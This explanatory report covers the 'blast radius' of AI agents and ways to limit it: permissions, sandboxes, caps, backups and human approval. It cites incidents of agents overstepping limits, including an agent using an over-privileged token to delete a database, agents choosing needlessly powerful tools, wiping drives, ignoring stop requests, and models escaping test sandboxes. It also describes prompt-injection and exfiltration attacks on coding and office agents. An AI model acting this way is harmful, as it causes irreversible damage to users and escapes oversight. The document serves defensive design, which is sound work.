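An explosion's blast radius is the distance within which it does damage. Engineers who run large online services borrowed the phrase to describe how much of a system fails when one part fails. Netflix engineers used it in their 2017 O'Reilly book on chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing faults in live systems to find weaknesses. The chapter *Minimize Blast Radius* describes the challenge as doing this "without accidentally blowing everything up". The engineers had to stop some of their own tests in an emergency because the tests affected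 more users than intended.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, designs its data centres to limit blast radius. Its backup power units used to be so large that they needed a dedicated room, which added risk and enlarged the blast radius. By late 2020 it had replaced them with a small unit in every rack of servers, according to *Blast Radius* (2021). AWS also recommends splitting a service into "cells", each a complete copy with a fixed maximum size. Its *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments that keep a hole in a ship's hull from flooding the whole ship.

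*Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) presents Physalia, an AWS database that follows the same principle. *Availability in AWS' Physalia* (2020), a set of notes on that work, compares recovery time to the length of an outage and blast radius to its width, meaning how many customers it affects. In an AWS presentation, Kang (2025) defines blast radius as the "maximum impact" that a system failure might have.

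Cloud operators usually worry that something will stop working. An agent can also do harm while working normally, so its blast radius depends on the actions it can take as well. Entrust's *Why Agentic AI Expands Blast Radius and How Identity Limits It* (2026) describes a support agent that has a small blast radius because it can only read help articles. With access to billing and account settings, the same agent could do far more damage. The example holds even though Entrust sells identity products for controlling such access.

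### Amazon's outages in March 2026

The phrase "blast radius" got wider attention in March 2026, when the Financial Times reported on an internal Amazon briefing. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Earlier that month, more than 22,000 people had reported problems with Amazon's shop, where customers could not check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that Amazon had removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

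Amazon disputes that AI caused a string of outages. It says the meeting was routine, only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems then allowed the engineer's error "to have broader impact than it should have".

The reports therefore confirm one AI-related incident, and Amazon's explanation of it is about blast radius. The AI tool gave bad advice, but the engineer's access and the surrounding systems determined how far the damage spread. A company whose agent has no permission to change anything may still need to consider what people following the agent's advice can change.

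### What an agent can reach and what it can complete

OpenAI's guide for security chiefs uses three terms to assess an agent. The table applies them to an invented support agent that can open 40,000 customers' records, draft emails for staff to send, and issue refunds of up to $50 without review.

| Term | Definition | The support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | All the data, systems, actions and destinations the agent has access to | 40,000 records, the drafts folder and the refund tool |
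| Effective blast radius | The harm the agent can still do after all enforced controls | Unjustified refunds, and disclosure of records by any route the controls leave open |
| Maximum completed effect | The most serious result the agent can bring about before another independent decision | As many refunds as it can issue before somebody stops it |

The maximum completed effect is the total of the whole run of refunds, not just $50, because the agent can keep issuing refunds without anyone else making a decision.

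Only enforced controls reduce the blast radius, so a rule in the prompt doesn't count. A decision also has to be independent to count as a limit, and approval by a second agent running on the same model may not be independent.

The guide also describes the effective blast radius as the "plausible" scope and severity of the remaining harm. Deciding what is plausible takes judgement, and a company may leave out an outcome because nobody on the team thought of it.

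### Blast radius, probability and actual harm

Blast radius is how much damage an agent can do when it fails, regardless of how likely it is to fail. An agent that mislabels one support ticket in 20 fails often, but each failure may take up only a minute of a colleague's time. An agent that can delete the customer database has a far larger blast radius, even if it makes a serious mistake only once in 100,000 tasks. A more reliable model makes the deletion less likely but doesn't reduce the damage if it happens.

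A glossary by the software vendor Antimetal describes blast radius as a property of a system's structure that exists before anything fails, so it doesn't measure the harm an incident actually caused. PocketOS's live database was within its agent's blast radius as soon as the agent could read the file containing the powerful token. The lasting harm was smaller than it might have been because the hosting company had kept other copies, but that luck didn't reduce the agent's blast radius.

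Some industry definitions are looser. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, offers "Scope X severity" as a quick calculation in *Zero risk isn't the job*. Scope ranges from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an anomaly to a serious incident. These categories are good enough for deciding which of a company's agents to examine first, though they can't be multiplied because they aren't numbers.

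### What goes into an estimate

An estimate of blast radius starts with the systems and people an agent could affect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on agent permissions, describes methods that use a permission graph, a map of which accounts can reach which resources. A failure could affect anything the agent's account can reach on that map, including resources it can reach with credentials it finds in files.

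The direct financial loss is usually the easiest part of the blast radius to calculate, but it is rarely the full cost. If an agent mistakenly sets a product's price too low, the company may lose money on each sale and then spend more contacting customers and correcting invoices.

Speed matters because an agent can take dozens of consequential actions while a person reads one alert, as Entrust points out. An agent may also keep going after it has done enough. *Music To Build Agents By* (Brooker, 2026) compares agents to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water after the basin is full. Brooker considers this the most common problem with agents, and it can happen without an attacker or an invented fact. He works on agent safety at AWS and promotes its policy tools in the post.

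The longer a failure goes unnoticed, the more harm a fast agent can do. A broken checkout page brings complaints within minutes, while a wrong bank account number may stay in a supplier's record until the supplier asks why nobody has paid. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain insider incidents. He argues that even responding within days is too slow for an agent.

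Reversibility is whether the company can undo the effect, and how difficult that would be. It can cancel a scheduled payment, but may have to negotiate or sue to recover one that has gone through. Once a stranger has read a customer's medical history, the company can't undo the disclosure. An effect can also become irreversible over time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent has been corrupting records for 40, every remaining backup contains some of the damage.

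Most individual agent actions seem reversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface and judged only 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible, so many of those 8,000 were probably minor. But the figure could understate the risk, because Claude judged each call separately. A thousand edits might each be easy to undo, but finding and undoing them all could take weeks. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easier to undo than elsewhere.

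Finally, the damage may spread to other systems. An agent that saves a wrong tax rate in a product catalogue could also corrupt invoices, accounts and tax returns if other software copies the rate. Antimetal's glossary warns about unmapped connections and about measuring the blast radius when systems are quiet. A service that copes with a fault when demand is low may fail under the same fault at peak demand.

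Many agents acting at once could also spread harm beyond the company. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) raises the possibility of "agent bank runs", in which financial agents all withdraw money at the same time, but describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far.

There is no standard formula for combining these factors. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by scope, reversibility, autonomy and whether anyone could detect them before they do harm, but its ratings are illustrative and not empirically validated. A single score would also require the company to decide how many dollars of losses equal one leaked health record. Listing the worst result for each kind of harm separately is more useful.

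### Agents that only read, agents that only draft

An agent that can't change anything may still have a large blast radius. For example, a company might give an agent read access to every personnel file so that it can answer staff questions about leave. If an employee asks why a colleague is away and the agent mentions a diagnosis, the company can't undo the disclosure. The estimate should therefore include everyone who can see the agent's answers and any outside destination the agent can contact.

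OpenAI discusses an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each message, the agent can't send one by itself. But this reduces the blast radius of the email tool only, because the agent has already read the records and could disclose them another way. For instance, it might put a customer's details in a ticket that an outside contractor can read.

How much human review reduces an agent's blast radius depends on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer will probably notice an insult in a draft, but may not notice that an attached spreadsheet has an extra column of other customers' addresses.

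### Small actions that add up

The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* describes a hypothetical agent that can issue refunds of up to $50 without review. A customer who wants $500 asks for ten refunds of $50, and the agent grants them all. Each refund is within the limit, but together they avoid the review that a single $500 refund would have required. The example comes from Madhuri Chandoor, who recommends monitoring the whole session for suspicious patterns. Her company, PromptHalo, sells a similar kind of security for AI agents.

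A limit on total refunds would be simpler for this case. For example, the company could require review once refunds to one customer pass $50 in a month. That wouldn't stop someone with ten customer accounts, so the company also needs a limit on the agent's total payouts.

Technical controls can have the same gap. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026) gives a sample policy that allows a refund agent to pay out less than $500 at a time but doesn't limit how many refunds it can issue. Elsewhere in the post, he suggests allowing one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price, so that the company can work out exactly how much the agent could refund in total. If a shop has 20,000 refundable orders averaging $60, the agent could still refund $1.2 million without breaking either rule.

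### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts issuing unjustified refunds of $50 at a rate of 200 a minute, and someone notices and stops it after 15 minutes. The loss is the size of each refund multiplied by the rate and the time:

$50 × 200 × 15 = $150,000

The company could detect the problem sooner, slow the agent down, or cap total refunds. The table compares different detection times with and without a $2,000 cap.

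| Time until someone stops the agent | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $2,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 15 minutes | $150,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 hour | $600,000 | $2,000 |
| 8 hours, overnight | $4,800,000 | $2,000 |

The agent reaches the cap after 40 refunds, or 12 seconds, probably before anyone has opened an alert. With the cap in place, the company's maximum refund loss no longer depends on how the model behaves or how quickly staff react. Without the cap, cutting the detection time to five minutes would still leave a possible loss of $50,000.

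If the $2,000 cap resets every day and nobody notices the problem for 67 days, the company could lose $134,000. Ten copies of the agent, each with its own $2,000 cap, can pay out $20,000 in total. The cap also has to count refunds as the agent requests them. If it relies on a total that updates once an hour, the agent could pay out $600,000 before the first update.

A cap can also do harm by delaying genuine refunds. A shop that normally pays 300 genuine $50 refunds a day needs a daily cap of at least $15,000, or customers will have to wait for a person to handle their refunds. An attacker could deliberately use up the cap to cause these delays. The calculation also covers only refunds, so recording this agent's blast radius as $2,000 would be a mistake if it can also read 40,000 customer records.

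### Whether the worst case is guesswork

The main objection to such estimates is that nobody can list everything an agent might do. Agents are useful partly because they solve problems in ways their developers didn't plan, and they can do harm in unplanned ways too. On this view, a company's worst-case estimate is limited to the harms its staff can imagine.

Clinton describes a case at Anthropic that supports the objection. The company had built an agent to help respond to security incidents. It could read system logs, draft a report, and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The worst outcome Clinton's team could think of was the agent posting mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel.

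In November 2025 the team moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any person arrived. It then messaged another agent, which had access to the code, and asked it to write a fix. The team had treated Slack as a way to send messages, but it also let the agent get code changed through other agents.

A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Clinton concludes that the controls worked. He says the worst case is now a proposed code change containing a line from the logs, which is still minor. But the agent's blast radius had grown without any new permission, and the team found out only afterwards. A company should therefore redo its blast radius estimate, as well as its tests, when it changes the model.

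Blast radius is becoming harder to estimate as agents use more general-purpose tools. Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute, studied 177,436 publicly available agent tools, using downloads to estimate use. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, drove the increase. A company can calculate the worst case for a refund tool, but a browser's worst case depends on every site the agent can log in to.

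A company can test a limit without predicting what the agent will do. To check the $2,000 refund cap, a tester can send 41 refund requests of $50 straight to the refund system and see whether it rejects the last one. The tester can then send hundreds of requests at once, or send them from several accounts. These tests don't require a model, and their results hold whatever later leads an agent to issue refunds. OpenAI similarly recommends testing controls at the point where they take effect, and recording both what the agent attempted and what happened.

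A limit restricts only the effects that pass through it. An agent that has reached its refund cap might still offer store credit or a discount code, which the cap doesn't count. Whoever estimates the blast radius has to think of these routes, which is partly guesswork. Narrower tools leave fewer routes, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the tightest containment that still lets an agent do its job. If an effect has no tested limit, the cautious estimate is everything the agent can reach. For an agent with a browser and an employee's login, that means everything the employee could open, change or send.

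## Limiting the damage: permissions, isolation and recovery

A company can reduce an agent's blast radius with controls that prevent an action, contain its effects or reverse them. For example, a payment system can refuse transfers above $5,000. A sandbox limits the agent to deleting files inside it. The company can restore deleted files from a backup if the backup survives and someone notices the loss in time.

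### The parser bug

OpenAI's example of a coding agent helps show what each control adds. The agent is working on a bug in a parser, code that interprets incoming data such as uploaded files. It may read the private repository that stores the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. While working, it reads a planted instruction to install an unapproved package and disable a security test.

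If the model follows the instruction, the package might steal passwords, and without the test an old weakness could return to the product unnoticed. OpenAI only outlines the example, but GitHub and Anthropic sell coding agents that already have most of the controls it requires.

### A rule in the prompt

The first defence is often a line in the agent's instructions, such as "never install unapproved packages". This rule is only guidance, because the model may still follow a planted instruction to install one. Denying the agent permission enforces the rule, because the system returns an error whatever command the model produces. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that protections in the model affect what an agent tends to do, "not what it is theoretically capable of doing".

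Agents often use more access than they need even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete it. For example, an agent could answer a question about a meeting with a tool that read only the calendar or one that opened the whole workspace. Six of the 11 models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks.

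Tool failures made the use of powerful tools more common. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after one narrow tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. Similarly, the PocketOS agent ran into a login problem and then used a token with far more access.

The team also told three small models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before using a stronger one. This helped, but less so once the narrow tools had failed. General safety training didn't reliably help. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this habit worked better, reducing it from 64.9% to 27.0% in another model, but that rate is still too high for a company to rely on the training.

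### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

An agent that logs in as a developer can do anything that developer can, such as merging code or opening other repositories. If it has its own identity, the company can give it fewer permissions, tell its actions apart from the developer's, and cut off its access without locking the developer out.

OpenAI describes how to narrow the agent's access further for each task. The developer's request creates a token that records who asked for the work, which agent is doing it and why. The harness exchanges that token for a short-lived credential that works only for a particular system and action. For the parser bug, the credential might last an hour and let the agent read one repository and write to one branch, a separate line of changes.

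GitHub applies similar limits to its Copilot cloud agent, which can send changes to only one branch and can't approve or merge its own pull requests. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, the agent also can't open other repositories and can access only the passwords and keys that someone has added to its environment.

The web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never holds the real GitHub credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy program outside the sandbox that accepts a limited credential from the agent, checks the repository and branch, then attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub. A malicious package could therefore steal only the limited credential.

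With these controls, the planted instruction can't affect other repositories or the main branch. The agent can still read all the code in this repository and put a harmful change on its own branch.

Short lifetimes also make forgotten credentials less dangerous. If the PocketOS token had expired an hour after Crane created it, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, so even a short-lived credential needs narrow permissions.

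The permissions a general-purpose agent will need are hard to predict. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) says this is because such agents handle varied tasks and choose tools as they work. Companies often settle for giving an agent every permission its role might require.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much limiting an agent's permissions reduces its exposure. The dataset has 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each of 15 permissions counts for one to three points depending on its risk, and an agent with all of them scores 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4%, equivalent to cutting the score from 31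 to about 5.

In achieving this improvement, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 made that mistake in 11 tasks but granted an unnecessary permission in 42, compared with 23 for the small model at comparable settings. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system would withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted would be necessary. No setting met both conditions. The 84.4% figure also includes permissions that the model removed by mistake, so it overstates the benefit.

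If an agent does the same job repeatedly, a company can find unnecessary permissions by experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) removes permissions one at a time in a sandbox and checks whether a coding agent can still finish the task. A test like this could wrongly classify a permission as unnecessary if the agent needs it only at the end of the year.

### Read-only access and sandboxes

An agent with read-only access can't change anything directly. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on routine repository work, gives the agent read-only permissions by default and uses a separate step to carry out any changes the agent requests. That step can open a pull request or post a comment, for instance, so the agent can propose the parser fix without general write access to the repository.

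The agent still needs somewhere to edit files and run tests. A sandbox gives it a working folder and blocks changes elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code enforces these limits with operating system features, and they also apply to any program the agent starts. If the agent installs the malicious package, the package runs under the same limits.

Anthropic warns that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. Without network limits, a misled agent could send out any sensitive files it can read. It could also change the system's settings to give itself network access unless its file access is limited.

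Inside the sandbox, the agent can still disable the security test in its copy of the code, and the package can damage anything in the working folder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, therefore lets users choose whether it can only read a folder, can also change its files, or can change files but not delete them. Under the last option, the agent can still replace a file's contents with nonsense.

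Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code. This is good evidence that sandboxing reduces interruptions, but it doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented.

Some popular agents lack operating-system-level isolation. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode has none. By default, OpenCode allows actions inside the project folder and prompts the user before acting outside it or reading files that usually hold passwords.

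Sandboxes can also fail. In mid-2026, several AI developers disclosed that models had got out of test environments, in some cases through an unintended internet connection or a configuration error, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Anthropic found that established isolation software held up well in its products, but a network proxy it had written itself did not. A company with a small security team is probably better off using standard components than building its own.

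### Limits on where data can go

A network allowlist is a list of addresses an agent may contact. If the malicious package tries to send the company's code to an address that isn't on the list, the connection fails. GitHub's firewall also adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, which could alert the developer to the planted instruction.

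The unapproved package may still get through, because GitHub's default list of permitted sites lets the agent download packages, and one of those sites could host a harmful one. *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (GitHub, 2026) describes how a company can set one list for all its repositories. The company could remove the default addresses and allow only an internal store of packages its security team has checked. GitHub also warns that the firewall covers only programs the agent starts, so other tools need their own limits.

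An agent that can reach only allowed addresses can still send data to an attacker through one of them. Outsiders showed Anthropic that a hostile file could make Claude Cowork upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork was allowed to reach because it can't work without it. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the user's session token. It concluded that allowing an address means allowing everything an agent can do there.

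Network limits matter most when a harmful request looks legitimate. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's safeguards detected nothing unusual. Anthropic argues that only limits on the agent's files and connections could have stopped the transfer.

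### Limits in the affected system

The agent's branch may now contain a parser fix, an unapproved package and a disabled security test. The repository can require automated checks before anyone merges the branch. One check can reject packages that aren't on the approved list, and another can run the security test from a copy the agent can't edit. A faulty parser fix that passes every test will still reach the human reviewer.

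OpenAI recommends placing limits as close as possible to the effect they control. A $5,000 payment limit in the harness applies only to payments that go through the harness. An agent that finds a password and contacts the payment system directly could pay more, unless the payment system has the same limit. PocketOS lost its database through this kind of gap, because Railway delayed deletions in its dashboard but not in its API.

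Databases can enforce narrow limits as well. A support agent's account might be able to change a delivery address but not delete a customer record or read salaries. The database should also limit the number of changes, so that an agent with permission to change one address can't change all 40,000 in a minute. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes filters that restrict both the number and the kinds of changes an agent can request.

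A limit applied where an action takes effect may have little information about the agent's task, which is why the subscription renewal passed every payment check. The company also needs to check the action against the task before the request reaches the payment system.

### Previews and staged release

A preview lists the effects of a change before it happens. Railway, for example, collects changes to a project so that a person can review them and discard any they don't want. A preview prevents damage only if the reviewer notices the dangerous change.

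*A Terraform Rename Shouldn't Delete Your Database* (Smith, 2026) describes a hypothetical case from the founders of Encore, which sells a platform for managing changes to cloud systems. An agent tidies some names in the written description that Terraform, a tool for building cloud systems, works from. Terraform then plans to destroy the database with the old name and create an empty one with the new name. A reviewer reading a long preview of the changes could mistake this for harmless tidying. Encore's solution is to require separate confirmation before deleting anything that stores data, which seems sensible whoever supplies the software.

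Releasing a change in stages limits the damage from mistakes that pass review. Suppose the parser fix corrupts one uploaded file in 500 and the product handles 100,000 files a day. The fix would corrupt about 200 files on the first day if every customer got it at once, but only about two if 1% of the traffic went through the new version. The company could then switch that traffic back to the old version.

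Someone has to detect the problem first, and two corrupted files are easier to miss than 200. The new version also has about a 14% chance of corrupting nothing that day, so a clean first day doesn't prove it is safe. And some actions can't happen in stages, such as deleting a database that all customers share.

### Backups and undo

A backup is useful only if the agent can't destroy it along with the original. The company can keep copies under a separate account whose credentials the agent never receives, and set the storage system to refuse deletions for, say, 30 days. It should also practise restoring them, since backups can fail, as TV4's did.

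A service may be able to undo one kind of deletion but not another. After Railway recovered PocketOS's data, a customer who had accidentally deleted tables asked for the same help in a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply pointed out that PocketOS had lost a whole storage volume, which Railway's safeguards covered, while this customer had run a command inside the database. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, another customer wrote that an agent had overwritten live data on a plan without backups. Railway replied automatically that it didn't restore data after "user-initiated actions".

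Restoring data can also do damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested ways of undoing a change that software had made to a file. Restoring the saved copy recovered the original text but erased anything a colleague had written since. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The tests used small artificial files, but a company that restores yesterday's database could lose today's orders in the same way.

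Coding agents often use Git to undo their edits. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that this restores the files but not the running programs, so the two may no longer match. Retrying interrupted work carries a different risk. If an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the reply arrives, trying again may pay the supplier twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends treating the result as unknown until the payment service confirms what happened.

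Some effects remain after any attempt to undo them.

| Effect | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a private file | Restore a saved copy | Loss of colleagues' later edits |
| New cloud server | Shut it down | The bill for the time it ran |
| Payment to the wrong supplier | Ask for the money back | The loss, if the supplier refuses |
| Customer records sent to a stranger | None that restores secrecy | The stranger's knowledge of the records |

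Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully reversing an action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. Disclosure always fails the last condition, so a company has to prevent it.

They also classified 536 tools that agents can use, and put 115 (21%) in the least reversible of five classes. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, because agents may rarely use the dangerous tools they have. The classifications are drafts made with AI help. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, agreed with only 75, and rated most of the others harder to reverse than the drafts had.

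There is little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers and finds that even fewer of them can undo their effects on outside systems.

### How many companies have these controls

The available surveys suggest that many companies give agents too much access, but firms that sell solutions to this problem paid for or took part in all the surveys.

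Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January online survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 43% said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% said theirs let agents work under a person's identity. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Shared accounts make it hard to tell which agent did what, or to cut off one agent without stopping others. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

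A second survey by the alliance, of 285 professionals, found that fixed keys, passwords and shared accounts were the most common ways for agents to log in, according to its summary. Strata, another identity company, sponsored the survey.

In the January survey, 74% said agents often received more access than necessary. But in a survey by the research firm EMA and the security vendor Cequence, 94% of 202 IT and security leaders were confident that their own agents didn't have too much access, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. Only 33% of those leaders gave agents the minimum access they needed. People may judge their own agents more kindly than agents in general, or may not know what access their agents have.

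None of these surveys inspected the respondents' systems. A company can get better evidence about itself by listing every credential its agents hold and checking what each one allows.

### What the controls cost

Limits block some legitimate work. If the parser fix really needs a new package, the agent has to wait for someone to approve it. Noyan also tested fixed rules against risky combinations of permissions, as a fallback for when the task-reading model fails. In three departments, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. That reduction would not justify the blocked work for most companies.

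Isolation also takes effort to run. Anthropic first put all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. When the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't run, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that they couldn't use their monitoring software to observe activity inside the virtual machine. Companies can collect its logs afterwards, but this is slower than watching live.

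Sandboxing may also slow an agent down. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a sandbox that saves the state of the files and restores it if a command goes wrong. This added 14.5% to the running time, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. That delay is worth accepting to protect a live database, but it could add several minutes to the work of an agent that makes hundreds of harmless edits.

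OpenAI warns that controls that hinder legitimate work can push staff towards less controlled tools. A developer who can't get a package approved might copy the code to a personal laptop and use an agent with no restrictions, leaving the company less protected than it would be with slightly looser controls. Staff need a quick way to request an exception, and an error message that identifies the limit that stopped their work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues for judging access controls by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

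### When the tools change

Companies need to reassess an agent's risks whenever they add a tool or an existing tool changes. For example, a supplier's update may allow a connection that could only read customer records to edit them. OpenAI recommends blocking newly added actions until the person responsible for the tool has reviewed them. This is especially important for tools that run on a supplier's servers, because the supplier can change them without the company installing anything.

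Combinations of tools also need review. An agent with both a command line and unrestricted internet access can bypass careful limits on its other tools. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Testing every pair may be impractical, so it makes sense to start with pairs that give the agent both access to sensitive data and a way to send it out.

Approval rules can also depend on what an agent has already done. Waghmare and Sufi applied different rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 runs in which they could link a successful attack to a specific action. A rule based on whether each action read or wrote something would have required approval for 18 of those actions. A rule that became stricter once the agent had read data would have required it for all 29, while adding only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The 11 additional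 actions would have needed approval only because the stricter rule counted visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out.

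## Human control: approving, watching and stopping an agent

An approval rule can make an agent stop and ask for permission, but whether this prevents harm depends on the person who answers. A company can have someone approve every action or only the consequential ones, watch the agent and interrupt it if necessary, or review its work afterwards.

| Arrangement | What the person can know | What they can stop | What they can undo |
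|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | Each proposed action, though often not how it relates to earlier ones | Any action, before it takes effect | Approved mistakes, if they are reversible |
| Approves consequential actions | The proposed actions that the company has classed as consequential | Those actions only | Other actions, if the company classed them correctly |
| Watches and can interrupt | What the agent is doing now, as far as the screen shows it | Whatever the agent hasn't done yet | Completed actions, if they are reversible |
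| Reviews afterwards | The result, and the steps if something recorded them | Nothing in that job, only later ones | Whatever is still reversible by then |

Companies can require approval for some of an agent's actions and monitor others. For example, an accounts team might approve each payment to a new supplier and check a sample of the routine payments on Fridays. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also control agents before the work begins, by setting limits and planning the task with them.

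### How failures change when agents work alone

Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases in which something went wrong between a person and an AI agent. They classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning the person took part in each step. In the other 242, classed as high autonomy, the agent led the work while the person delegated it, approved proposals or watched. They define agents broadly, so the incidents include companion chatbots, smart speakers and Tesla's Autopilot.

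They sorted the failures into 12 modes, all of which occurred at both levels of autonomy. Three modes concern what people can do after something goes wrong. In "no timely intervention", someone can see the failure but has no real chance to stop it. In "intervention or handoff failure", someone tries to stop the agent or take over and doesn't regain control. In "no effective repair", the people affected can't undo or correct the result.

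| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | 6 incidents. Apple's AI news summary announced a darts champion before the final | 54 incidents. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 incidents. Replika's chatbots kept making sexual advances after users rejected them | 17 incidents. An agent kept deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop |
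| No effective repair | 22 incidents. Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false accusation three days after its removal | 20 incidents. Google's Antigravity wiped a drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin |

When a system has little autonomy, its failures are usually in what it writes, which a reader can doubt and the company can try to remove, although it may come back. Highly autonomous agents more often fail through their actions, and how much can be repaired depends on what the action left intact. The harm may also fall on someone who never used the agent. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

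Like the figures in the Agent Incident Registry, these counts don't measure how often failures happen, so 54 against 6 doesn't mean autonomous agents are nine times as likely to act too fast to stop. The databases cover a decade, and the high-autonomy incidents come largely from its later years, so the comparison is partly between old and new products. The team's search also missed cases. When they checked 280 of the records the search had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that more than 200 others did too.

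The high-autonomy group also mixes people who approved a plan in advance with people who saw only a summary at the end, so the study can't rank the four arrangements. It does identify several ways an approval step can fail. The agent may skip the step, or there may be no step for the one operation that matters. The agent may inherit the permissions of the person whose judgement the step relied on, as Kiro did at Amazon. The reviewer may also stop reading the requests.

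### Why approval weakens

That last problem is much older than AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research in which people monitored reliable automation less closely. Researchers also found automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence.

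A Tesla driver who died in a 2016 crash had used Autopilot regularly for months. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings. Computer security has a milder version of this problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that Android users paid little attention to permission screens and that people noticed security warnings less the more often they saw them.

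People can stop paying close attention to what they approve, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. With agents, this is usually called approval fatigue. One cause is the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged users' files, found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

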